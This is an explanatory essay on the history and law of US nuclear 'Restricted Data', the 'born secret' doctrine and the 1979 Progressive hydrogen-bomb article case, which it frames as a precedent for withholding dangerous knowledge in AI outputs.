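# Secret from creation: US nuclear Restricted Data as a precedent for withholding dangerous knowledge in AI outputs

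## What Restricted Data is and how information becomes secret at creation

Restricted Data is the legal category under which the United States keeps information about nuclear weapons secret. Most official secrets start as ordinary government information that an official later decides to protect, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". On the government's reading of the law, the information is born secret even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government or seen classified material. If a physicist working at home from library books came up with a new weapon design, it would be a state secret on this reading. Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that she might have no right to possess it without a security clearance. AI models can also produce text that no official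 has reviewed, which is why the rule is being discussed again.

The rule combines two claims that people often confuse, that secrecy is automatic and that it applies no matter who produced the information. Congress certainly chose automatic secrecy. Government lawyers were already discussing in 1947 whether Congress also meant to cover the ideas of private citizens, and Congress has never settled the question.

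### From voluntary silence to the Atomic Energy Acts

Physicists were the first to keep nuclear physics secret. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and by the following February Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, was asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their papers on fission, for fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. The effort failed that year because Szilard and his allies could not reach a clear understanding with the French group, and the Americans disagreed among themselves. When the scientists raised the matter with the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June, Quist reports, the physicist Gregory Breit had a review system running. Authors sent in their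 papers, sensitive ones went to a handful of researchers, and journals would eventually print them under their original dates so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

One of the withheld papers reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. But a halt in publication can also reveal information. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), retells how G. N. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through the foreign journals early in 1942 and saw that Fermi, Szilard and Teller had all stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a Soviet bomb.

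In 1942 the US Army took charge of the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, and tightened the secrecy around it. Everything about the project was secret, including its existence, and hardly more than twenty officials had formal access to information from all its parts. Many leading academics worked under this system during the war, and Quist suggests that peacetime controls on science seemed less strange to them afterwards.

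The first version of the postwar law was far more liberal than the one that passed. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have left "basic scientific information" free and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information", within the limits of the Espionage Act. The bill changed over nearly four months of hearings and closed sessions, during which news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the senators that the Espionage Act had gaps. For example, he said, it did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered. The committee also tried to find a workable line between science and technique, but gave up in April 1946. It renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and put the whole subject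 into a new category, Restricted Data.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also made the commission the owner of all fissile material in the country (the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon) and of nearly every plant that could make it. The senators did not expect secrecy to last. They acknowledged in their report that other nations would make the same discoveries, because "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over".

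By 1953 American companies wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civil nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress replaced the 1946 law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opens by declaring that atomic energy has peaceful as well as military uses. From 1955, companies that accepted the commission's security rules could see Restricted Data useful to their business. Automatic secrecy narrowly survived the revision, almost unchanged.

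### The definition, and why secrecy is the default

The 1954 definition, which the Department of Energy's page *Restricted Data* repeats, covers "all data" on three subjects, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

The definition of Restricted Data begins with data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Congress added the word "design" in 1954 and defined it broadly to include research and development data as well as drawings and specifications. Representative Holifield complained during the hearings that it covered "almost the complete field of research and development". A related statute, 50 USC 47f, excludes the means of transporting or propelling an atomic weapon from its definition of the weapon if that means is a separable part, so a missile that carries a warhead is not itself an atomic weapon.

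The definition also covers the production of "special nuclear material", the Act's term for fissile material: plutonium, uranium enriched in certain isotopes, and anything else officials add to the list. This part covers methods of enriching uranium, which private companies have had commercial reasons to study.

The last part of the definition covers the use of that material to produce energy. Read literally, this makes the physics of every nuclear power station secret, and for a time it nearly was. Even after the commission relaxed its rules in August 1948, it allowed no unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or the development of reactors. Officials later declassified most of civil nuclear power piece by piece, but Congress left the definition as broad as before.

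Under the exception for declassified data, information leaves the category only when an official acts, so it stays inside if officials do nothing or have never heard of it. Quist argues that the Act gives the government no power to make anything Restricted Data, only the power to release it. The statute does not call the data "classified", but its provision for declassification implies that the data is. Richard Hewlett, then chief historian of the Department of Energy, found in a study of the rule for the House committee that the Atomic Energy Commission almost never used the phrase "born classified" either. The Commission nevertheless worked on that assumption, so officials had to review hundreds of thousands of wartime documents before they could release them.

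Congress came close to giving up automatic secrecy in 1954. An early draft of the bill would have released Restricted Data after three years unless the commission made a specific finding that it should stay secret. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled the bill, replaced that idea with a more radical one, requiring the commission to classify information by an actual decision, as other agencies did. J. Lee Rankin, an Assistant Attorney General, then testified that prosecutors in a spy trial would have to prove that someone had properly classified the stolen information, and might have to put secret classification guides into evidence to do it. The committee went back to the old wording, apparently because of his testimony about prosecuting spies rather than concerns about people who develop such information privately.

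The Department of Energy's practice has since moved somewhat away from the statute. Under regulations it issued in 1998, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally decide, in writing, before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. This requirement gives private researchers real protection, but it fits poorly with a statute that makes the information secret from creation.

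### How the machinery works

The Act still uses the term "the Commission", but the Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1975 and the Secretary of Energy now holds its power to declassify. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section that follows it, the Secretary must release whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and must keep all Restricted Data under continuous review. The stricter 1946 test allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect defence and security, and almost any disclosure about weapons has some adverse effect. The undue risk test lets the Secretary weigh the harm against the benefit.

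The 1954 Act also created a second way out of the category. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move information into a class called "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still secret despite its name, if they judge that it relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and can be adequately protected as defence information. The transfer is meant to let members of the armed forces see the data on a military clearance, without the special one that Restricted Data requires. The government still may not give it to another country except under a formal agreement for cooperation. Since 2013 the two departments have also been able to move weapon-design information back into the Restricted Data category.

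The criminal law comes next. The main offence, which the U.S. Code lists as *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and passes it to any other person. How serious the crime is depends on the state of mind:

- A person who intends to injure the United States, or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, faces up to life in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both.
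- A person who only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data in one of those ways faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person has the first of these, actual intent, and it carries the same maximum penalties. Someone who acquires it out of curiosity does not commit this offence. The original Act also allowed the death penalty if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States, but Congress removed that penalty in 1969.

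A much lighter offence, set out in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to present and former officials, soldiers, contractors and licensees. They face a fine of up to $12,500, but no prison term, for knowingly telling an unauthorised person something they know, or have reason to believe, is Restricted Data. The offence requires no harmful purpose. Prosecutors have ten years to bring the graver charges. They also needed the Attorney General's express direction to bring those charges until Congress removed that safeguard in 1990, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes.

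Together, these provisions restrict a private person less than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Having the idea or writing it down is not a crime. Telling someone else is a crime only if the speaker intends harm or has reason to believe that harm will follow. Without such intent, guilt depends on "reason to believe", a standard that Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University whose 1980 article the House committee reprinted, thought so easy to satisfy that it endangered public debate about nuclear matters. The text of the main offence also does not require that the speaker knew, or should have known, that the information was Restricted Data, although the lighter offence for officials does. Courts had said very little about these questions by then, and the House committee could find no reported case under the communication section before 1979 that did not involve espionage.

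When officials judge that someone is about to break the Act, the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* section lets the Attorney General ask a court to forbid it. A court order that forbids publication in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards, is called a prior restraint. American courts require a very strong justification for one. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that the government had failed to provide it when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Cheh found no sign that anyone in Congress had expected the injunction section to apply to newspapers and magazines, but the government used it that way in 1979.

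### How ordinary classification differs

A statute defines Restricted Data, so no president can change the definition by order. The rest of the American secrecy system is based on presidential orders. Relyea (1998), in *Managing Secrecy*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, traces that system from armed forces regulations of 1912 to the first presidential order, which Franklin Roosevelt issued in March 1940. Later presidents narrowed the rules in 1953, 1972 and 1978 and widened them in 1982, all without a vote in Congress.

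| | Restricted Data | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nobody; the definition in the Act applies by itself | An official with authority to classify |
| Whose information | Anyone's, on the government's reading | Information that the government owns or controls |
| When secrecy starts | When the information comes into existence | When the official makes the decision |
| How it ends | The Department of Energy declassifies it, with the Defense Department's agreement if it concerns military use | An official declassifies it or, under some presidents' orders, a time limit runs out |

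President Carter's 1978 order on classification barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless the researcher had drawn on classified information or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in the work. The order made an express exception for the Atomic Energy Act, so this limit did not apply to Restricted Data.

An agency can also have the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a private inventor's patent application. In 1980 the Department of Energy was sponsoring 76 such orders on privately owned applications. Unlike with Restricted Data, an official has to read the application and ask for the order, so the inventor doesn't first learn that the idea is secret by being prosecuted.

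### Did Congress mean to cover private ideas?

The government's case starts from the wording of the definition, which covers "all data" without limiting whose. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section begins with an instruction to take the intent of Congress from the words used there, which favours a literal reading. That reading may show that a private physicist's design is Restricted Data, but it doesn't show what powers officials have over the physicist.

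According to Hewlett's study of the commission's files, Attorney General Tom Clark wrote in July 1947 that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic work, whether or not the government sponsored it. He admitted that applying the Act to private activity raised difficulties, and suggested adding a phrase such as "whatever the source of origin" to remove the doubt. The commission sent his letter to the Joint Committee, which took no action.

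For more than a decade the commission avoided the problem by keeping all work that involved Restricted Data under contracts or access agreements. Then private companies took an interest in uranium enrichment, and in 1964 the commission's staff drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, that claimed authority over Restricted Data from people who had never taken part in the government's atomic programme. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, was not persuaded that the commission had this authority. He reasoned that controlling private ideas would have been a drastic step, and that if Congress had meant to take it, he would have expected the Act to mention it alongside the reasons for its other domestic controls. He also found no such authority in the provisions the commission relied on. He read the sentence about controlling the dissemination of Restricted Data as a statement of policy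 that granted no power. The clearance rules applied to contractors and licensees, which implied that the commission had no authority over anyone else, and the offences seemed to him to deal with treason and conspiracy.

Franklin Parks, the commission's lawyer on the subject, conceded that this argument had "substantial merit". He replied that the overriding public concern in 1945 and 1946 was to protect the secret of the bomb, and that the information provisions had to be read together and in that light. Hewlett judges that Parks did not strictly refute Barrett. The Justice Department accepted the regulation anyway, on condition that the commission removed the references to criminal penalties. When the commission published its draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association replied that information in every other field of defence is "born free". It called the statutory support for controlling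 private data "fragile" and the regulation unconstitutional. The commissioners were still not convinced after two more rounds of revision, and they shelved Part 26 in 1969. The agency went back to negotiating no-cost contracts with companies, which gave it legal control that did not depend on the disputed reading.

Cheh took up the question again after the 1979 case, using the congressional record. She found that neither house had debated private information in 1946 or 1954, and that speakers nearly always assumed Restricted Data was something the government owned. That assumption was natural in 1946, since the same Act gave the government the material and the plants. In 1954 the dean of Michigan's law school wrote to the Joint Committee to ask whether data counted as restricted before anyone had reported it to the commission, but he got no answer. The 1954 Act also denies the commission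 any power over information beyond what the law grants, and the commission had asked Congress to leave that clause out. Cheh concluded that courts should not read such a doubtful power into an ambiguous law. In her view, if the Act covers private ideas at all, it does so only through the criminal offences, and officials cannot require private researchers to obtain clearances.

Cheh's evidence for Congress's silence is good, but it is less clear that nobody noticed the issue. Some of the best evidence that people did is in her own footnotes. At the 1954 hearings, Representative Durham asked whether a physicist who had never dealt with the commission or seen a classified document might write a newspaper article that counted as classified. He thought this possible, and it worried him. The witness, from the New York City Bar, was also worried, because the innocent might be punished along with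 the guilty. Two men who had worked on the 1946 bill, James Newman, counsel to McMahon's committee, and Byron Miller, one of the bill's draftsmen, wrote in a 1948 book that it made no difference whether data came from a government laboratory or from a scientist's private research, because "the interdict covers them in either case". Cheh gave this some weight but found no evidence that Congress had shared their view.

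Most likely, the draftsmen meant the rule to cover private ideas, a few members of Congress saw that it might, and Congress as a body never considered the question. The literal words favour the government, but they are weak support for a power to silence people who have no obligation to it, and the Justice Department's own lawyer thought so in 1965. The judge in 1979 granted an injunction without ruling expressly on the point. The House committee reserved judgement the next year, and Congress has never added the five words Clark suggested.

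## The Progressive case of 1979

In March 1979 the government asked a court to stop a magazine from printing Restricted Data, for the first time since Congress created the category more than thirty years earlier. The magazine was *The Progressive*, a left-leaning political monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its editors wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bombs of 1945. The writer said he had worked only from unclassified sources. A federal judge kept the article out of print for six months. The government then dropped the case, four days after an appeal court heard arguments and before the court could rule.

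### How the article reached the government

The editor, Erwin Knoll, and his managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned the piece in 1978 from Howard Morland, a freelance writer and air force veteran who had taken only a few science courses as an undergraduate. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), Morland spent six months reading and asking questions, interviewed Energy Department officials, toured weapon plants and museums, and studied the Congressional Record. In his article, which Time put at 3,350 words, he explained in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works and argued against the secrecy around it.

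Four physicists who took part in the events wrote *Born Secret*. They worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which is government-funded but does not design weapons, and Day mailed them the draft in February 1979 for a technical check. None of them knew any secrets about hydrogen bombs, so they couldn't tell how closely the draft matched a real one. They found serious errors, no quantitative information, and a couple of ideas that were new to them. They agreed that any well-qualified research group would come up with the same ideas if given the task. Most of them thought publication would do no harm, but George Stanford warned Day that it might remove some of the subject's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day thought that removing the mystique was one of the main reasons to publish.

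Another copy went to a graduate student, who passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens called the magazine and urged the editors not to print it. When they rejected his arguments, he gave the draft to the Energy Department and told the editors he had done so.

The editors also sent the department a copy themselves, with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. It arrived on 27 February, according to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The officials concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned Day and Knoll and asked them not to publish. An assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met them the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret portions so that the rest could appear. The editors refused to cut anything. On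 7 March their lawyer told the department that they would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day.

The first judge disqualified himself, and the case passed to Warren, in Milwaukee. On 9 March he heard both sides and issued a temporary restraining order, which barred publication until a fuller hearing. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, his account for the magazine that November, Knoll complained that Warren had issued the order before reading the manuscript.

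James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, spent part of the following day phoning the editors of four leading newspapers to calm them and to keep the article from appearing elsewhere. One editor asked whether he was acting because of the precedent or the article itself. "Both," Schlesinger replied. "Either would be sufficient." At first the press was inclined to give the government time. The New York Times wrote on 11 March that a monthly could tolerate a week or two of restraint, but two weeks later it accused the government of trying to intimidate the judge.

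### The evidence on each side

Both sides presented their evidence as affidavits (sworn written statements), and the magazine printed excerpts in *The United States vs. The Progressive* in May 1979. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, swore that publication would "irreparably impair the national security of the United States", but added that he was not a scientist and had relied on the other government statements for the technical content. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, had a doctorate in physics and could judge that content himself. He warned that publication would substantially increase the risk that hydrogen bombs would spread. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, was certain he would have heard if anyone had made the information public before.

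Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, impressed Warren most. Bethe judged that the manuscript, "despite a number of technical errors", correctly described the essential design and operation of hydrogen bombs. He had not found that description in the public literature and did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew it. He had served on a panel that assessed other countries' nuclear capabilities, and he expected publication to speed up those countries' progress substantially.

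The physicists for the defence replied that Morland had reported nothing a competent physicist could not work out. One wrote that an encyclopaedia entry by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors, would provide enough information. According to another statement, the work would take hours rather than years. Theodore Postol of Argonne filed two affidavits to show that certain concepts were already in public sources. His Argonne colleagues Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh and Stanford swore more cautiously that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists, using public sources and ordinary reasoning, would probably get at least as far as Morland. They made the statement in support of a proposal by the American Civil Liberties Union that Warren appoint such a panel. He declined because he thought it would only add to the expert opinions he already had.

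Secrecy also limited what the defence could prove. Five university physicists signed affidavits for the magazine although they could not legally read the article. Two refused a security clearance on principle, and the Justice Department would not clear the other three before the hearing. Knoll and his colleagues could not read the secret filings in their own case. Their lawyers could read them under restrictive conditions, but could not tell their clients what was in them.

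Most witnesses on either side were badly placed to judge what an outsider could work out. The government's experts had known for decades how the hydrogen bomb worked, which, according to one defence affidavit, made it hard for them to tell what the open literature would suggest to someone who did not. Most of the magazine's experts could not check Morland's account against a real weapon. Ray Kidder was the most valuable defence witness because he could both judge what the open literature suggested and check the account. He worked at Livermore, had once had extensive responsibility for designing hydrogen bombs, and thought the government was wrong.

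By arguing that the article was dangerous, the government also revealed that it was largely right. The physicist Jack Rosengren swore in a public affidavit that Morland had gone far beyond any other publication in identifying the type of design used in American weapons. Readers could not have known that from the article alone. DeVolpi and colleagues wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain that the affidavits were themselves a breach of security. Some weeks later Glenn's staff sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, was one of seven papers that printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

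### Warren's opinion

Warren delivered his opinion on 26 March and signed formal findings on 28 March, the date used for the case. He was deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which would keep the article out of print until a full trial. The government had to show that it would probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Warren also had to weigh the public interest and the harm to each side. He acknowledged a heavy presumption against the order because it was a prior restraint. He relied on *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 decision in which the Supreme Court had suggested a very narrow exception for cases such as publishing troop locations in wartime.

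Warren first had to decide whether the article contained anything secret. After studying the affidavits, he found that it contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. He accepted that some of the material was public, but credited Morland with skill in finding it. Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and make good guesses. Warren compared him with G. I. Taylor, the British physicist who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from photographs in Life magazine. A determined person with some knowledge could learn things from open sources that were far from obvious to others.

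Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized nation time by helping it avoid blind alleys. Only five countries had the weapon some twenty-six years after the United States first exploded one, and Warren took this as evidence against the claim that the information was easy to come by. He answered the argument that others would eventually develop the bomb anyway by saying that time can matter, and pointed to Hitler's failure to get his V-weapons ready soon enough to affect the war.

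The magazine relied on the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers ruling, but Warren saw important differences. Those papers dealt with events three to twenty years old, whereas the Morland article concerned weapons still in use. In his reading, the government had also given no convincing reason for secrecy in the earlier case beyond possible embarrassment. The difference he called most vital was that Congress had passed a statute on this subject. He held that the Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covers publication in a magazine and is neither too vague nor too broad to apply to the defendants.

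Warren then turned to the requirement that the defendants have "reason to believe" the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The editors argued that they had no such reason if other countries already had the information or could easily get it. Warren treated this as a question of fact and, having found that not all of the data was publicly available, concluded that the defendants did have reason to believe publication would cause harm. He did not ask whether they actually believed it, though Knoll had said he was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the country.

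Warren never defined the standard more closely than that. His findings record that officials had told the editors on 1 and 2 March that publication would help foreign nations. If such a warning is enough, the government can give any writer "reason to believe" by issuing one. Warren did not say that the calls and visits were decisive, and a later judge could read him as relying only on the article's contents.

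He then compared the consequences of wrongly ruling against each side. An error against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights" and, as far as he knew, impose the first restraint of its kind in American history. An error against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that a country can repeal a bad law or overturn a judge's error but cannot reverse deaths, and he called this the "disparity of risk". He could see no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, so he thought the magazine would lose little.

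This comparison gives great weight to the worst possible outcome on one side without accounting for how likely it is. Warren found that the article could help some countries build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Annihilation would require many further steps, including a government's decision to build the weapon and another to use it. He nevertheless concluded that the harm would be "direct, immediate and irreparable", the test that Justice Potter Stewart had set out in the Pentagon Papers case. It is hard to see how the harm from a head start on a programme lasting years could be "immediate".

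Warren also wrote that he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, because the harm alone justified it. The case is therefore weaker support for secrecy from creation than it first appears. In *'Born Classified'* (1979), published three days before the ruling, James Goodale, the New York Times's chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers fight, called the government's "born classified" theory unique. Warren applied the Act's definition of Restricted Data to Morland's work but never discussed whether Congress had meant it to cover private citizens.

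Judge Warren did not want to issue the injunction. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle out of court, and Warren gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to accept a panel of five mediators: two weapon scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The magazine's lawyer told him that the magazine's First Amendment rights were not negotiable, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren granted the injunction, saying he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid a ruling that "may well establish a dangerous precedent".

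### When public facts add up to a secret

The government's compilation argument to Warren was that it could classify and censor even information from public sources if drawing the pieces together created an immediate and irreparable danger. Warren accepted much of it. He found that the secret portions contained some information already scattered through public sources, but that Morland had given a fuller and more accurate account of the weapon than any earlier publication.

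Bethe and Kidder argued over the same question by letter from April to July 1979. Morland published their letters, with an introduction, in *The 1979 Bethe – Kidder Correspondence* (2002). Kidder began by sending Bethe several articles that he thought revealed the secret, most of them about fusion energy research. Bethe answered that no single article did, and that a foreign reader who put two of them together might get the idea but would have to be very astute. He was somewhat reassured by his belief that the most creative scientists "do not usually read very much".

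Kidder replied that they were imagining different readers. A government that seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb would set up a competent study group to search the literature systematically. He put the chance that the group would miss the articles, or fail to understand them once they were side by side, at nil. He also used the cabinet secretaries' affidavits against Bethe, writing that "one can't have it both ways." If the secret was as important as the secretaries had sworn, a foreign government would not look for it in a haphazard and amateurish way.

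Bethe accepted that Kidder had found the source of their disagreement, and that a government interested in hydrogen bombs would probably set up such a group. But he doubted that every country able to build one was interested, and thought publication might persuade a government that the weapon was within its reach and lead it to start a nuclear programme it would otherwise have avoided. He called the earlier disclosures "a slow leak rather than a blow-out". Kidder answered that a country would have to carry out a series of nuclear tests, at political risk, to get a reliable hydrogen bomb, and that this would matter far more to its government than a magazine article whose accuracy it could not assume. In his reply of 14 June, Bethe said these arguments were well taken, but that he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as its first line for as long as possible.

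Their exchange ended with a short handwritten note from Bethe. He still disagreed with Kidder about why France had taken so long to build a hydrogen bomb, but on two of the published documents he wrote, "you are right." Kidder took this to mean that Bethe had given up the case for secrecy. The note is better evidence that Bethe accepted the specific points in Kidder's last letter about what the two documents contained or referred to. Even this concession meant that the government's most respected witness had underestimated what was already in print, since he had earlier called one of the documents "entirely clean". Neither side submitted the letters to the court, so none of this reached Warren.

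### The reports on the open shelves

The editors soon had stronger evidence. They learned that the government had mistakenly declassified two weapon reports, which had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, for several years. Staff removed them once officials discovered the error. On 11 June the two sides formally agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Batzel had been certain that he would have heard of any such release.

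The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He heard the argument behind closed doors on 12 June and refused three days later, in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He began with the rule, from an earlier case about a book on the CIA, that classified information is not in the public domain unless the government has officially disclosed it. The reasoning behind the rule was that readers discount rumour but believe an official who is in a position to know. Warren then held that the two reports had not put the information in the public domain either, because the government had released them by mistake and an earlier release does not stop it from protecting information later. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them.

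The judge also reviewed the newspaper, magazine and encyclopaedia articles that the defence had collected, including two that a Milwaukee reporter had written during the case, and found them speculative and vague. He said that possibly two of the three concepts had been available to the public when he issued the injunction, but that only Morland had described all three accurately and in detail.

Warren's reasoning makes it very hard to show that a secret is out. Outsiders' articles don't count as proof because no official has confirmed them, and official documents don't count if an official released them by mistake. His point about confirmation has some merit, since a guess is less useful to a weapon designer than an answer known to be right. But Morland was also an outsider guessing from public sources, and the clearest confirmation that he had guessed well came from the government's own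 affidavits. Warren's second opinion was secret at first, and Knoll wrote that autumn that the magazine's editors had still not been allowed to read it.

### The Hansen letter and the government's withdrawal

The editors had meanwhile asked for a faster appeal. On 2 July the U.S. Supreme Court (1979) refused to order one, without considering whether the injunction was lawful. The majority reasoned that the magazine had given up any right to a faster appeal by taking almost three months over its own brief and not making a proper request until 15 June. A dissent argued that appeals courts should review an order against publication without unnecessary delay, and that the appeals court in this case had failed to do so by waiting until after its summer recess.

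Three judges in Chicago heard the appeal on 13 September and turned down a government request to hold the hearing in private. By then, according to Knoll, the government had admitted that two of the three concepts were public and said that Morland had got the third wrong. It had also added the argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all.

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, brought the case to an end. He had been running a contest for amateur hydrogen bomb designs based on public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. He pieced together a design from the entries and his own reading, without having seen Morland's description, and described it in a letter of about eighteen pages to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could work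 out, and to ask why the government had not prosecuted several prominent figures who, he claimed, had revealed real secrets.

The department classified the letter, but Hansen had already sent copies to several newspapers. On 15 September the government obtained a restraining order against the Daily Californian, which had planned to print it. The Chicago Tribune told officials that it would publish parts of the letter and challenged them to stop it. On Sunday 16 September, before the Tribune did so, The Press Connection in Madison published the letter in full, including a diagram.

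The Justice Department dropped its suit the next day. Its spokesman, Terrence Adamson, said the letter had exposed the three critical concepts the government was trying to protect, which left nothing for the court to decide. He also said the disclosure had injured the United States by making the knowledge easier for other countries to get. Administration sources told the news agency UPI that Hansen's account was more accurate than Morland's, according to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979).

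Knoll and the Argonne physicists doubted that this was the whole explanation. Newspapers reported that most of the Justice Department lawyers on the case had urged the Attorney General to drop it. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the Los Alamos reports had already ruined the government's case, and that the letter let it withdraw while preserving its reading of the Act. They had helped the defence, so they were not neutral. But the government had good reason to avoid a ruling. It had conceded much of the factual dispute, and on appeal it could have lost the secrecy provisions as well as the injunction.

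The magazine wanted a decision, and in a brief of 24 September its lawyers argued that the government could otherwise do the same thing again, to the same defendants or to others, and escape review each time by dropping the suit. The appeal court was not persuaded. By Knoll's account it lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the entry for 1 October in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) reads only "DISMISSED". *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

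### What precedent remains

Warren, a trial judge, had ruled at a preliminary stage that the government would probably win. No full trial followed, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning on the merits. The appeal court gave no reasons for anything it did, so it neither approved nor rejected his opinion. In American courts, a trial judge's decision does not ordinarily bind other judges, even in the same district, though they can follow it if they find it persuasive. The courts have therefore not decided whether the Constitution allows the government to silence a private person under the Atomic Energy Act.

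The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for judicial decisions about classification, but names no case in which a court has relied on it. No court seems to have stopped a publication under the Act since. In September 1979, the columnist Anthony Lewis worried that other administrations could cite the government's success in keeping a magazine silent for half a year as a precedent.

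The Act's criminal provisions also went untested. When the Justice Department dropped the suits, it opened an inquiry into whether anyone had broken the Act or the court's orders. Officials told reporters that they suspected government scientists, including some at Argonne, of leaking secrets. On 4 September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

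## The case for keeping a narrow class of weapon knowledge secret

The government dropped its suit against *The Progressive* but kept the rule that nuclear secrets are secret from creation. As the Cold War ended, the Department of Energy examined that rule twice. In 1992 a four-person working group finished the department's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), after consulting more than 200 people in the weapons programme, other agencies, Congress, industry and campaign groups. A larger group under Albert Narath then reviewed every kind of secret the department held and published its conclusions in the *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). Both groups wanted the government to keep protecting the details of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about whether the law should still make those details secret automatically.

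### The defenders' argument

Defenders of secrecy begin with the scale of the potential harm. Narath's group thought that even a primitive nuclear weapon would be a grave threat to the United States and its allies, and it advised officials to protect weapon information when in doubt. Judge Warren reasoned similarly in 1979. Officials can release information later if they were wrong to keep it secret, but they can't take it back once it is out.

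The 1992 working group called publication "essentially irreversible" and described two releases that later helped weapon programmes. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission declassified an early electromagnetic method of enriching uranium because it thought the method was too inefficient and expensive for other countries to use. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq was using it. The commission also released the technology for recovering plutonium from spent reactor fuel, to help start a civil nuclear industry, and India recovered the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from spent fuel. The Iraqi case is weaker evidence than it appears, because Denmark had already built such a machine and described it at an open symposium. The Indian case is stronger evidence, although India also had a Canadian reactor and American heavy water.

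Defenders think secrecy can still be useful after a leak. Narath's group argued that officials may be right to keep a fact classified even after someone has leaked it or worked it out independently, because an official release would confirm it for countries that were still unsure. So although a published design cannot be recalled, the harm from publication comes in degrees, and continued secrecy can limit it.

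The group also asked what secrecy can protect. A government can protect its own plans and decisions for as long as it controls them, since nobody else can derive them. Any skilled investigator can discover a fact of nature, so before classifying one, officials should ask how long a rival would need to find it. Methods and devices, which make up most weapon design knowledge, are harder to judge because there may be several ways to reach the same result. A rival might search for years without finding the American solution, or might quickly invent another. The group conceded that secrecy "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country's first nuclear weapon, and claimed only that it could add significantly to the time and cost of developing more advanced ones. The working group had similarly described the purpose as gaining time for political solutions.

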